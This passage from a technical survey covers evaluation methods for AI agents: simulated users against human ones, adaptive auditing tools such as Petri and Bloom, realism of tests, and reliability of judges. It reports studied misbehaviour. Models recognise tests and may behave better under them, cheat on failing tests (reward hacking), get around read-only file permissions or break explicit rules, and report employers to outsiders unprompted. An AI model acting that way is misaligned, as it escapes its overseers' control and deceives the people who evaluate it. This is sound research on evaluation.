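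The components of the index matter more than the total. GPT-4o sounds very little like a customer, but the agent's success with it, compared by difficulty level, was almost as close to the human results as one group of people was to another. Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched the human level on outcomes exactly but had an index of only 60.3, while GPT-5.1 had a high index (73.5) and a calibration error of 17 points. For an airline that wants to know its agent's success rate, the calibration error is more useful than the index.

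Even so, the agent looked better with most general-purpose models playing the customer than it did with people. It succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% of those with simulators. Zhou, Sun and colleagues call this an "easy mode" and attribute it to simulated customers who cooperate and reveal everything early. But Jain and Sandhu found that premature disclosure barely changed the success rate, which makes early disclosure a less certain explanation. The simulated customers' patience with the agent's mistakes may matter more.

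Simulators were also poor at rating conversations. GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations as the people who had taken part in them. It scored the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than they did on a three-step scale, and its overall performance higher by 18% of the scale. It was slightly stricter than they were about whether the task had succeeded. The direction of the rating error may depend on the setting. *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025) had 40 people shop with Amazon's assistant Rufus and then built a simulated twin of each one. The twins rated their own satisfaction more conservatively than the shoppers had.

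### Which tasks and which people

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, asked whether the gap is the same for everyone. They first tested a GPT-4o agent on τ-bench's retail tasks, changing only the model that simulated the user. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the user and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

They then selected 18 tasks for a study with people. GPT-4o had simulated the customer five times on each task, and they chose three tasks for each possible number of successes, from zero to five. There were nine groups of about 40 people, except for one group of 22, and each person attempted four tasks. The groups covered speakers of Standard American English and of African American Vernacular English in three age bands, and young adults in India, Kenya and Nigeria.

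For participants in the United States, the calibration error was 15.1 points. The simulator underestimated the agent's success on harder tasks and overestimated it on easier ones. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of people on tasks where it had never succeeded with the simulator, and with 39.0% on tasks where it had succeeded with the simulator 60% of the time.

The agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with speakers of Standard American English (SAE) and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The difference remained significant after adjusting for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty, and it reached 19 points among people aged 55 and over. Testing with a simulated customer would have missed most of this disparity, because it produces one success rate for everybody. The calibration error was 11.7 points for SAE speakers and 20.3 for AAVE speakers.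 Among adults under 35, it was 13.0 points for SAE speakers and 18.9 for both AAVE speakers and Indian participants.

Some of each error is noise. A group of 40 people produces only about 27 conversations per difficulty level, so even a perfect simulator would show an error of roughly 7 points by chance. The contrast between the two American dialects rests on larger samples and is fairly convincing. The ranking of the smaller groups is less convincing, and the differences in success between countries were not statistically significant.

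### Why the two studies point in different directions

Zhou, Sun and colleagues found that simulators mostly inflate agents' success. Seshadri and colleagues found that simulators inflate it on moderately difficult tasks but understate it on the hardest ones. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the two groups designed their studies to answer different questions.

Simulated customers appear to underestimate the agent on the hardest tasks partly because of how Seshadri and colleagues chose those tasks. They defined difficulty by the same five simulated runs that they later compared with people, so some tasks in the 0% group were probably easier than they looked. An agent with a true success rate of 20% with a simulated customer will fail all five runs about a third of the time. This selection effect cannot easily explain the fall from 60% to 39.0% on moderate tasks, so the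 overestimate there is stronger evidence, although it rests on three tasks.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues used every task and removed most of this noise by averaging difficulty over all their simulators. Their study is therefore the better guide to the average bias across a benchmark. It provides little evidence about differences between users, because 89% of the participants reported English as their main language, 66% were White, and each task had only three human conversations. Seshadri and colleagues had roughly 75 conversations per task and recruited the groups they wanted to compare, but they covered one domain and compared people with a single user model.

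The two teams also used different agents, and people's own mistakes complicate both comparisons. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators. They blamed the user alone for 62.2% of the human failures and 40.0% of the simulated ones. Real customers would make some of these mistakes too. Others come from role-playing, since a participant can misread a written instruction about which keyboard to exchange, while a real customer usually knows which one she wants. Zhou, Sun and colleagues kept only conversations that a model judged to be good role-play, which probably removed some of these mistakes and raised the human success rate. Neither study observed real customers, so both measure the gap between simulated customers and people playing customers.

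### Attempts to build better simulators

Telling the model to behave more like a person has had mixed results. Zhou, Sun and colleagues prompted GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. On 50 tasks, its politeness moved towards the human level, but it expressed doubt twice as often as people. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points. When Seshadri and colleagues limited polite phrases, the error shrank for Indian and Kenyan participants and for speakers of African American Vernacular English, but grew for the others. Giving the customer an Indian name and city reduced the error for India by 7.9 points, while using a Kenyan name and city increased the error for Kenya by 8.6.

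Another approach is to train a user model on real conversations. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* describes work by Naous and colleagues, in which assistants scored considerably worse with trained user models than with ordinary simulators. The lower scores may mean that the trained models are more realistic, but they don't prove it. In Zhou, Sun and colleagues' comparison, the agent also did worse with all four specialized models than with people. The researchers attribute this to the models' difficulty in following complicated instructions, and some of the models even introduced themselves as customer-service staff.

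More recent systems imitate individual users more closely. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) converts a recorded session into a numerical summary of the user's behavior, turns the summary into instructions, and adds examples from similar sessions to the benchmark's usual prompt. But matching individuals is difficult. Sun and colleagues' twins agreed closely with their shoppers on whether to buy, but only about 2% of the pairs chose the same product.

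It is also hard to tell whether a simulator has improved. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) deliberately damaged a simulator in ten ways, for example by making it approve broken work or favour one agent, and checked which measures detected the damage. An adapted version of the behavioural index from Zhou, Sun and colleagues detected none of the ten. Measures adapted from *VISTA* (2026), a toolkit for simulating users, detected five, but gave higher scores to simulated users that approved broken work than to undamaged ones. The test shows that simulated users can sound about right while their judgement is badly wrong. It used sessions in which people built things such as web apps and games, so the result may not carry over to customer service.

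Zhou, Hsu and colleagues' own measures detected all ten defects, but this is less impressive than it sounds because they designed those measures after seeing what the other measures missed. They then compared six simulators on 351 real sessions. No simulator was best at all three things they measured: ranking agents as real users would, matching the behaviour of users as a group, and staying true to each user's goal and requirements.

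### Using simulated users despite the gap

Simulated users are fast and cheap, and they can repeat the same request to every version of an agent. In Jain and Sandhu's study, the user model with the best balance of cost and obedience, Gemma-31B, cost less than 2 cents per conversation. Developers often need only to know whether a new version is better than the old one, and for that an accurate success rate may be unnecessary. If the simulator adds the same error to both, the error cancels:

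measured difference = true difference + (gap for the new version − gap for the old version)

The cancellation fails when the change affects how the agent deals with people. For example, if the airline's new version asks fewer questions, simulated passengers who volunteer everything won't expose the problem that real passengers will. The comparison is safer for a change to how the agent searches for flights, because that is less likely to interact with the passenger's behaviour.

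Zhou, Hsu and colleagues compared simulators' rankings of nine agents with a ranking based on real users' reactions. The simulator that ranked the agents best reached a Kendall's τ of 0.67 (the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order), so it ordered about 30 of the 36 pairs correctly. The simulator with the best overall score reached 0.44, or about 26 of 36. Such rankings are useful for eliminating weak agents but too unreliable for choosing between two good ones.

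Both comparison studies recommend checking simulated results against results from real people, and Zhou, Sun and colleagues suggest doing so on a smaller set of tasks. The airline could do this as follows.

1. Run all 100 tasks with at least three user models from different developers, and report the success rate for each. If a new version wins with one user model and loses with another, the result depends on the simulator.
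2. Read a sample of conversations for departures from the instruction, including successful ones. Discarding only the failures that a simulated passenger caused would raise the score, because some successes also come from passengers who gave too much away.
3. Have people play perhaps 30 of the tasks, three people per task, with the same agent, tools and checker. The tasks should range from easy to hard, and the people should resemble the airline's passengers in language, dialect and age.
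4. Sort the tasks by difficulty using separate runs from those in the comparison, which avoids the selection problem in Seshadri and colleagues' study.
5. Report simulated and human success side by side, by difficulty and by user group, and say whether the order of the versions stays the same.

With ninety human conversations, the airline can detect a gap of about 14 points, the size Zhou, Sun and colleagues found, but not one of 3 points. Ninety is also too few for firm conclusions about any one group of passengers. If the airline also uses human conversations to improve its simulator, it needs a separate set for the check, because the simulator may match only the people it was tuned on.

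## Sending an agent to test another agent

So far, the simulated passengers have followed instructions written before the conversation began. Suppose the airline wants to know what its agent does when a passenger falsely claims that another employee already promised a refund. If none of the 100 instructions includes that claim, the 400 episodes probably contain no evidence about it, and better scoring wouldn't help. The developers could write a new task with a fixed script, or they could send a second agent to play the passenger, with the goal of creating the situation and the freedom to adapt. If the airline's agent asks which employee made the promise, the testing agent can invent a name and keep pressing for the refund.

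### Creating the situation

In *Online Agent-as-a-Judge*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built such a tester for a life-simulation game about a family of five. The game has no correct end state to check, so they use 32 criteria, such as whether a character who agrees to fetch a coffee does so, or how a character responds to an insult. The tester, which they call the online judge, plays a member of the family. It can speak and act only as the other characters can, but it also has read-only tools that show relationships, memories and recent events. It runs a loop for each criterion.

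1. Inspect: it looks up who is nearby, how they are related and what has just happened.
2. Plan a probe: it chooses a situation to create, a way to create it, and the responses that would count as a pass, a fail or insufficient evidence.
3. Elicit: it creates the situation, for example by asking the target for a coffee.
4. Observe: it records the reply and what the target does over the following turns. A character who agrees and then wanders off has failed.
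5. Decide or continue: it stops if the evidence supports a verdict and more probing is unlikely to change it. Otherwise it tries a different probe until the session's time runs out, and a separate step then scores whatever evidence there is.

A probe can supply the behavior it is meant to test. If the criterion is whether a parent protects a child from danger, the online judge can tell the parent that the child is reaching for a knife, but it must not warn the child, because that is the parent's task. A separate model call, the probe gate, reviews every probe and sends unsuitable ones back with a reason. The online judge's words never count as evidence for a pass.

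Ryu and colleagues tested three kinds of character, from random rules to an agent with memory and plans, in three sessions each, which gave 288 verdicts per judge. For comparison, two other judges worked from recordings of ordinary sessions. One read the recordings, and the other, an agentic judge, could search them. All three judges used the same model and scoring rules.

| | Gave a pass or fail | Gave a pass or fail on conflict criteria | Agreed with human labels | True passes found | True failures found |
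|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge reading a recording | 56% | 19% | 33% | 64% | 8% |
| Agentic judge searching a recording | 54% | 22% | 40% | 51% | 32% |
| Online judge | 92% | 100% | 70% | 82% | 60% |

The agreement figures exaggerate the difference in judgement, because a verdict of "insufficient evidence" counts as a disagreement even when the recording doesn't contain the situation to be judged. The agentic judge gave about 156 pass or fail verdicts and matched the human label on 104 of them. The online judge gave about 265 and matched on 180. Both matched the human label on about two-thirds of their pass or fail verdicts, and the online judge agreed more often overall because it had something to judge more often.

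The testing agent still missed 40% of the failures. It was weakest on memory, where it agreed with people only 33% of the time, because the relevant event may have happened much earlier in the session and a new probe doesn't make it more recent. Testing all the criteria took about 21 minutes, compared with roughly an hour for a designer testing by hand.

### Petri and Bloom

Two open-source tools from Anthropic use testing agents to look for undesirable behaviour, such as deceiving users or resisting shutdown. Petri, released in October 2025, is for exploration. A researcher writes a seed instruction, which is a short description of what to investigate. Two models, an auditor and a judge, then test the target.

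- The auditor turns the seed instruction into a scenario. It writes the target's system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the conversation), invents tools, plays the users and makes up the tool results. It can also roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try something else.
- The judge scores the trajectory on several dimensions, so that people can find the most worrying ones and read them.

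The first release included results for 14 models on 111 seed instructions. In some episodes, the target tried to report its employer's wrongdoing to outsiders without being asked. Follow-up tests showed that models sometimes did this even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. A fixed test of whistleblowing might easily have left out such harmless cases.

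Rolling back makes episodes harder to count. Suppose the auditor tries four versions of a conversation and the target deceives the user only in the second. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports three figures for such cases: whether the target deceived the user in the last branch (0 here), whether it did so in at least one branch (1), and the average over all branches (0.25).

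*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) takes a description of one behaviour and estimates how often a target shows it. It does this in four stages.

1. Understanding: an agent reads the description and any example trajectories, and writes out what the behaviour is and how it might appear.
2. Ideation: it writes many scenarios that could bring the behaviour out, each with a situation, a user, a system prompt and an environment.
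3. Rollout: an agent runs the scenarios, playing the users and the tools.
4. Judgment: a judge scores each episode from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appeared, and another model summarizes the whole set.

The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of episodes that score at least 7. Gupta and colleagues measured four behaviours in 16 models this way, with three sets of 100 episodes for each combination of model and behaviour.

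The airline could use Petri to discover that its agent offers compensation whenever a passenger mentions a lawyer, and then use Bloom to measure how often this happens across 100 different complaints. Neither tool is good for checking whether the agent changed a booking correctly. A state check does that better, and Gupta and colleagues advise against using Bloom to decide whether a task was completed.

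Bloom's developers validated it in two ways. First, they scored 40 trajectories by hand, covering 12 behaviours, and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models using Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores put the trajectories in the same order. Claude Opus 4.1 reached 0.86 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 0.75. These two models had an advantage because the developers had refined the judge's instructions by studying the two models' mistakes. Forty trajectories across 12 behaviours leave only three or four per behaviour, too few to show that the judge works for any particular one.

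Second, they altered models to show ten quirks, such as flattery or excessive enthusiasm, by adding an instruction to the system prompt that the tester and judge could not see. Bloom distinguished the altered model from the normal one for nine of the ten. The exception was self-promotion, which the normal model already showed at a similar rate. This was a fairly easy test because Bloom looked for the quirks using the same descriptions that produced them. It shows that Bloom detects large differences in behaviour, but developers comparing two versions of an agent usually care about small ones.

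Petri 3.0 has since integrated Bloom and separated the auditor from the target, so users can modify either one. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, dates the release to May 2026, when Anthropic also gave the project to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. Anthropic hopes independence from any AI developer will make Petri's results more credible. The current documentation, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, lists the red team at the AI Security Institute as a partner.

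### When the target recognizes the test

A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in real use, which would make it look safer than it is. In Souly and colleagues' scenarios, which gave models a chance to sabotage safety research, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the possibility of a test in 36.3% of cases when it could reason before answering and in 26.5% when it could not. For a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 17.1% and 12.7%.

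Souly and colleagues distinguish between suspicion the model gets from the environment and suspicion it gets from the task. A codebase that is too tidy or a tool result that contradicts an earlier one is a fault in the simulation that the tester should fix. A request to help retrain the model itself may seem suspicious no matter how realistic the environment is. That matters less if real users make the same request, because the model would be just as suspicious in real use.

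Counting a model's remarks about being tested misses any model that recognizes a test without mentioning it. The realism win rate avoids this problem. A judge sees two trajectories, one from a test and one from real use, and has to pick the real one.

realism win rate = comparisons in which the judge picks the test / all comparisons

If the judge cannot tell them apart, the rate is about 50%. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) uses this rate to study audits for reward hacking, which means getting the reward without doing the work. In the paper's five scenarios, a user asks a coding agent to make a failing test pass without editing the test. The test contains a requirement that no code can meet, so the agent has to either say it can't make the test pass or cheat.

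An ordinary Petri auditor, which invents everything itself, had a realism win rate of 4.6%. When Kissane and colleagues gave it a library of real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases to copy or adapt, the rate rose to 32.8%. The change did not significantly affect how often the target, Claude Sonnet 4.5, cheated.

This is some evidence that artificial surroundings were not the main reason for the cheating rate in the original audits. It doesn't show that realism is irrelevant, or that the target behaves the same way in real use. With only 50 audits per condition, a cheating rate near one half would have had to change by about 20 percentage points to stand out from chance. The judge also identified the more realistic audits about two-thirds of the time. Kissane and colleagues note that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain whether it is in a test, and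 these audits may never have reached that point. The result also covers only one behaviour. When they repeated the experiment with the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, cheating increased slightly, with a large margin of error.

### What happens when tests become more realistic

Results for more recent models are less reassuring. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026), the auditor drafted several versions of each action. A copy of the target criticized the drafts for signs of a test, then chose the most realistic one. Across about 149 seed instructions, this had the following effects.

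| Target | Realism win rate, ordinary Petri | With criticism and redrafting | Concerning behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | fell |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | rose |

Each target judged its own audits, so a low win rate may reflect a more observant model rather than a worse simulation. None of the rates is close to 50%.

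Some of the decline in concerning behaviour in the last column came from changes to the scenarios, so the column doesn't isolate the effect of fooling the target. GPT-5.5's worst behaviour in the ordinary audits was drastic action, such as emailing a regulator when it found wrongdoing and had no person to turn to. The redrafted audits gave it someone to contact, and it raised the matter inside the organisation instead. A separate score for how closely the audit followed its seed instruction fell from 0.88 to 0.73 out of 1 for GPT-5.5.

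Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) had the same problem. A filter that made the auditor rewrite implausible actions, together with more careful seed instructions, produced a median drop of 47.3% in Claude models' remarks about being tested. But the more realistic scenarios placed opportunities to misbehave later in the conversation, among routine material. Some targets missed these opportunities and so scored better without having resisted anything.

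Real materials help most when the surroundings reveal that a scenario is a test. In a scenario where a model could prevent its own shutdown, Kissane and colleagues' library left the win rate near 0%. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15.0%, and then adding the library raised it only to 19.3%. Realistic wording may not be enough either. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* describes a generator whose individual messages were hard to distinguish from those of real users, but giving it to a Petri auditor did not make whole audits more realistic.

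For coding agents, an add-on called Dish runs the target inside the same software that developers use, such as Claude Code. According to Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish*, this software supplies the system prompt and the tools, so the auditor no longer invents them. On coding tasks, Ahlqvist and colleagues found that Dish raised the win rate from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6, but only from 2% to 3% for Opus 4.8.

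Ahlqvist and colleagues also tried spending roughly the same budget on letting the auditor make more attempts along different branches instead of redrafting. The worst branch contained more concerning behaviour than the redrafted audit but looked less real. More attempts are better for finding faults, but realism matters more when the developer suspects that the target behaves well only during tests.

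### Giving two targets the same test

An adaptive tester doesn't treat every target alike. Suppose the airline's old agent grants the false refund claim at once, and the new one grants it only after eight increasingly inventive messages from the tester. Both episodes count as failures, although the new agent is clearly better. Two equally good agents can also get different results if the tester gives up early on one and persists with the other.

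Repeated tests of the same target can differ widely. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* reports that an ordinary Petri auditor, starting from the same short idea, changed the files, the task and the amount of pressure from one run to the next, so five repeats were closer to "five different audits that share a topic". Results also depend on the tester. When Gupta and colleagues used GPT-5 to run scenarios for the enthusiasm quirk, the altered and normal models differed by about 1 point out of 10, compared with about 6 points for the other testers. An elicitation rate therefore depends on both the target and the tester, so comparisons between targets have to use the same tester.

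The simplest remedy is to keep the seed instructions the same. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic ran every target on the same 181 seeds with the same two auditors. Even so, the scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because their absolute level depends on how many seeds could bring out the behaviour, and that number is largely arbitrary. Meridian Labs has since let users select built-in seeds by identifier, which makes it easier to repeat a chosen set.

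Fixing the scenario as well removes more of the variation. A blueprint specifies the files, system prompt, tools and auditor's persona before the audit starts. The blueprint study ran 16 scenarios five times each, with and without blueprints, on Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. With blueprints, the file structure was identical across repeats and the important contents were similar. The auditor still sometimes disobeyed its instructions by nudging the target towards sabotage, so blueprints reduced the variation but did not eliminate it. Bloom can repeat a test exactly by sending every target the same single message, but the test then can't adapt to the target.

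Replay keeps a real beginning and lets the tester improvise the rest. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, took 100 real coding sessions, cut each at a suitable point, and had an auditor continue from there for up to three exchanges. Every target started from the same 100 sessions. In a sample of 90 audits, the continuations had a realism win rate of 0.42, almost the same as the 0.43 for the real sessions they came from. Audits that Petri built from scratch scored 0.29. (The judge was a different model from Kissane and colleagues', so these figures are not comparable with theirs.)

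In one of Lim and Neo's scenarios, the agent has to edit a file that turns out to be read-only. Each of the three targets got around the protection in 87 to 94 of 100 sessions. Lim and Neo repeated the sessions with an explicit rule against editing such files or changing their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro never broke the rule, while Kimi K3 broke it in 13 sessions. Different starting points cannot explain this contrast because the sessions all began from the same ones, though the auditor's improvisation adds some noise. Another weakness is that a Claude model produced every recorded beginning, while none of the targets was a Claude model. A target might notice that it did not write the earlier messages, but the study did not measure this.

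Replay does not guarantee that the target encounters the situation being tested. Another scenario was meant to give the target a chance to misuse a colleague's login details, but in some sessions the target never ran a command that would have revealed them. A target that never finds the details gets the same score as one that finds them and leaves them alone, so it helps to report how often the opportunity arose alongside the rate of bad behaviour.

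In the airline example, suppose a tester plays 100 passengers, makes the false refund claim in 80 conversations, and gets an improper refund in 20. The agent failed in 20% of all conversations, but in 25% of those where the tester made the claim. To compare a new version of the agent with the old one, the developers can save the conversations up to the claim and have the same tester continue from there with both versions.

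Neither percentage predicts how often passengers will get improper refunds, because the tester creates the situation far more often than passengers do. A rough estimate multiplies two rates:

frequency in service = how often the situation arises × how often the agent fails when it does

If one passenger in 200 makes such a claim, and the agent fails with 25% of them, about one conversation in 800 ends in an improper refund. The true figure may be lower if real passengers give up sooner than the tester. The one-in-200 rate has to come from records of real conversations, which a testing agent cannot supply.

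## Choosing how each episode is scored

Each episode leaves a trajectory and a database that the airline's agent may have changed, whether the agent talked to a scripted passenger or an adaptive tester. To score an episode, the developers need to know what happened and what should have happened. Scorers differ in how much information they have about each, which explains many of their mistakes.

### The evidence each scorer uses

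A state check passes an episode when the final database, D, equals the correct one, D*. It doesn't use the conversation, so an agent's false claim of success can't change the result. For the same reason, it can't detect anything that doesn't affect the final database.

A judge works from text. You and colleagues write its verdict as

ŷ = J(x, C)

where x is the thing under evaluation, such as a trajectory, and C is whatever else the developers supply, such as a rubric or the airline's policy. The judge J has to reach the verdict ŷ from x and C alone.

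You and colleagues describe an agentic judge as a loop with these parts.

- a_t ~ π(· | s_t): given its findings so far, s_t, the judge chooses a check a_t, such as looking up a reservation. The first findings, s_0, are the trajectory and the supplied context.
- o_t = Ω(a_t): the check returns a result.
- s_{t+1} = u(s_t, a_t, o_t): the judge adds the result to its findings.
- ŷ = g(s_T): after T steps, it turns the findings into a verdict.

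Developers may set the checks in advance or let the judge choose each one based on the result of the previous check. Asking a model for the same overall verdict three times and taking the majority doesn't make it an agentic judge, because no call uses the result of another.

A judge can check whether the agent actually moved a passenger's flight by reading the tool results in the trajectory or, if the judge is agentic, by looking it up. But either kind of judge has to work out from the policy whether her fare allowed the change. In a state check, D* already reflects whether the change was allowed.

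### Four scorers on the same episodes

Im compared four scorers by having each grade the same 2,160 episodes, 24 for each of 90 airline and retail tasks from τ²-Bench. The agents were GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini.

- The state check compared the final database and the required actions with the benchmark's answer.
- The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, read the conversation and the tool calls. It had neither the policy nor the correct end state.
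- A second judge was identical except that it also had the policy.
- A simple rule compared two facts: whether the task called for a change to the database, and whether one occurred.

One of these episodes is the polite conversation in which the agent cancelled a reservation against the policy. The judge passed it, although the state check and the rule both caught the error. The judge's transcript included the cancellation, but the judge apparently did not classify it as an error.

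The judge agreed with the state check on little more than half of the episodes. It passed 929 of the 1,007 episodes that the state check failed, and failed only 17 that the state check passed.

To find out which scorer was right, Im and a colleague labelled 120 episodes without seeing any scorer's verdict or the correct end states. For each episode, they judged whether the agent handled the request correctly (which can mean refusing it), whether it complied with the policy, and whether it was right to change the database or leave it alone. They confirmed 11 forbidden writes, which are database changes the agent should not have made. The judge passed all 11, with or without the policy. Because the transcripts had a length limit, Im repeated the test with full transcripts. The judge then passed 10 without the policy and 11 with it.

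Im also tried stronger judges on the full transcripts. In this table, the first two columns of figures show agreement with the human labels, weighted to represent all 2,160 episodes. The last two columns are unweighted counts from the labelled sample.

| Scorer | Agreement on handling the request | Agreement on the decision to write | Forbidden writes passed (of 11) | Fully correct episodes failed (of 55) |
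|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 60.4% | 58.1% | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with policy | 61.5% | 59.8% | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.7% | 60.3% | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 61.5% | 59.3% | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.7% | 67.3% | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 58.0% | 55.7% | 0 | 40 |
| Simple rule | 76.6% | 70.8% | 0 | 2 |
| State check | 81.8% | 75.8% | 0 | 9 |

With the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol caught every forbidden write, but only because it failed most episodes, including correct ones. It failed 96% of the episodes in which the agent's decision to write was wrong (51 of 53) and 73% of the fully correct ones (40 of 55). Without the policy, it failed 64% and 20%, respectively. The gap between the two rates, which measures how well the judge separates bad episodes from good ones, was 44 points without the policy and 23 with it.

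Im's experiment doesn't establish why, but a likely reason is that the judge and the annotators applied the policy differently. The airline policy sets many conditions, and a capable model can probably find a step in most conversations that fails to meet one. The annotators had agreed to treat an episode as compliant if its final state complied, even if the agent had made and corrected a mistake. The judge received the policy without that guideline, so some of its 40 wrong verdicts may reflect real lapses in procedure that the annotators excused. The smaller models had the opposite problem, since the policy hardly changed their verdicts.

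The simple rule did well, but its perfect score on forbidden writes was guaranteed by how they were defined. Im counted a write as forbidden if the annotators judged the decision wrong and the benchmark's answer included no write. The rule fails every episode with an unexpected write, so it had to catch all 11. The full set of 53 wrong decisions is a fairer test. The rule caught 24 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy caught 34, and the state check caught 40. Most of the rule's misses were episodes in which the task required a write and the agent made one, but with the wrong content or at the wrong time.

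The rule also depends on knowing whether the database should change in each task. The airline's developers know this for generated tasks, because the generator can record it with the rest of the correct outcome, but they don't know it for real passengers' requests. Im suggests specifying it for each type of request. That works for a question about baggage, but whether a cancellation should go through depends on the fare and the timing, and deciding that correctly is most of the agent's job.

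The human labels are imperfect too. Annotators agreed on whether the agent had handled the request in 84% of episodes. They agreed on policy compliance in only 65%, rising to 74% after a meeting to clarify the criterion. None of the four original scorers did better on policy compliance than answering "compliant" every time. The results come from two domains and judges from a single company, so the exact rates may not apply elsewhere. Still, the results show that a judge's strictness can change completely with the model and the prompt.

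For the invented airline, whose judge passed 240 of 400 episodes, the obvious next step is to run a state check on the same episodes. The generated tasks already have correct end states, so this takes almost no extra work. The developers can then read the episodes on which the two scorers disagree.

### When the judge can inspect the environment

Many tasks, such as improving a slide deck or researching a question on the web, have no single correct end state that a program can check against. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang et al., 2026) measures how much access to the environment helps a judge on such tasks. It has 155 tasks and 516 trajectories, with each trajectory labeled a success or a failure by human annotators, checking programs or, for some search tasks, a vote among six models. For tasks involving files, databases and office programs, the researchers replayed the agent's actions to rebuild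 the final environment so the judge could inspect it. For search tasks, the judge could browse the web.

They scored the judges by F1, which combines precision P (the share of episodes the judge passed that were true successes) with recall R (another name for sensitivity):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The table gives F1 as a percentage for the two models they tested both with and without tools.

| Type of task | GPT-5-mini, no tools | GPT-5-mini, tools | DeepSeek-V3.2, no tools | DeepSeek-V3.2, tools |
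|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad search | 60.8 | 65.9 | 63.7 | 72.5 |
| Deep search | 68.4 | 75.7 | 62.9 | 82.1 |
| Files | 60.4 | 67.5 | 60.3 | 72.6 |
| Databases | 65.5 | 67.3 | 66.3 | 72.7 |
| Presentations | 45.1 | 76.3 | 58.4 | 83.1 |
| Text documents | 48.4 | 72.2 | 69.8 | 78.6 |
| Spreadsheets | 64.4 | 81.9 | 70.1 | 79.7 |
| Average | 59.0 | 72.4 | 64.5 | 77.3 |

Tools helped both models on every type of task, by about 13 points on average. They helped least with databases, the category closest to the airline's work. This may be because a database agent's trajectory already contains its queries and their results as text, while a record of clicks in a presentation program shows little about the finished slides.

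The absolute F1 scores make the judges look better than they are. If half of the trajectories are successes, a judge that passes every trajectory has 50% precision and 100% recall, for an F1 of 66.7. Shi and colleagues kept the file and database trajectories roughly balanced, so GPT-5-mini's 67.3 on databases is about what it would have scored by passing them all.

A better model can also make up for missing tools. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 75.1 without tools, more than GPT-5-mini with them. More rounds of interaction improved the scores, but more reasoning did not reliably help. GPT-5-mini's average rose from 72.4 at low reasoning effort to 76.0 at medium, then fell to 73.8 at high.

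You et al. compared agentic judges with ordinary ones on three older benchmarks, where a judge picks the better of two fixed responses, and found no uniform advantage. On JudgeBench, which tests objective correctness, the best agentic system scored 66.7 and the best ordinary one 67.7, while the other four agentic systems scored between 44.8 and 51.9. On RM-Bench, one agentic system led clearly with 83.7, but the other four scored below all the ordinary ones.

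These results are compatible with AJ-Bench because the two comparisons test different things. Shi et al. kept the model the same and changed only its access to tools, on tasks where important evidence was often missing from the trajectory. You et al. compared complete systems built on different models, and the ordinary judges had been trained for this kind of comparison. A fixed pair of responses also has no environment to inspect. A judge can still run code or search for a fact, but it can't look up a reservation, for example, so an agentic judge has fewer chances to benefit from gathering evidence. You et al. say that these benchmarks only partly measure the ability to seek evidence.

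Extra checks take time and money, and a judge can investigate the wrong claim or misread what a tool returns. You and colleagues warn that the resulting verdict may look well supported because it comes with a trail of evidence. A judge with tools could also change the environment it is inspecting, so the airline should give it a read-only copy of the database.

Database access alone probably wouldn't have helped Im's judge with the cancelled reservation, because the transcript already showed the cancellation. It might help if the agent never looked up the fare, because the judge could look it up, but the judge would still need to apply the policy correctly.

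### Scoring the result and the steps

Outcome scoring measures whether the episode ended correctly, and process scoring measures whether the agent proceeded correctly. They give different results when an agent refunds the right amount to the right passenger without first checking that she is eligible. The database is correct and the passenger is satisfied, but the agent would also have refunded an ineligible passenger. If most simulated passengers are eligible, outcome scoring will rarely expose the problem.

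Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested whether judges notice such lapses. A script handled simulated customer-service requests without mistakes, and a program then inserted a single fault into copies of these runs. There were 300 faulty runs and 100 clean ones. In 200 of the faulty runs, the agent's final reply was identical to the one in the clean run.

A judge that read only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of those 200 faulty runs, depending on the type of fault. But it flagged the clean versions just as often, so it hadn't detected anything. When the same model read every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 faulty runs and none of the 100 clean ones. The instructions mattered too, because when the model read every step but was told to assess only the reply, the gap between the shares of faulty and clean runs it flagged fell from 100 percentage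 points to 69.

In another 50 runs, the agent's reply contained an invented promise to the customer, and the step-by-step judge flagged only 9 of those runs. A judge that checks the agent's steps won't necessarily check what the agent told the customer.

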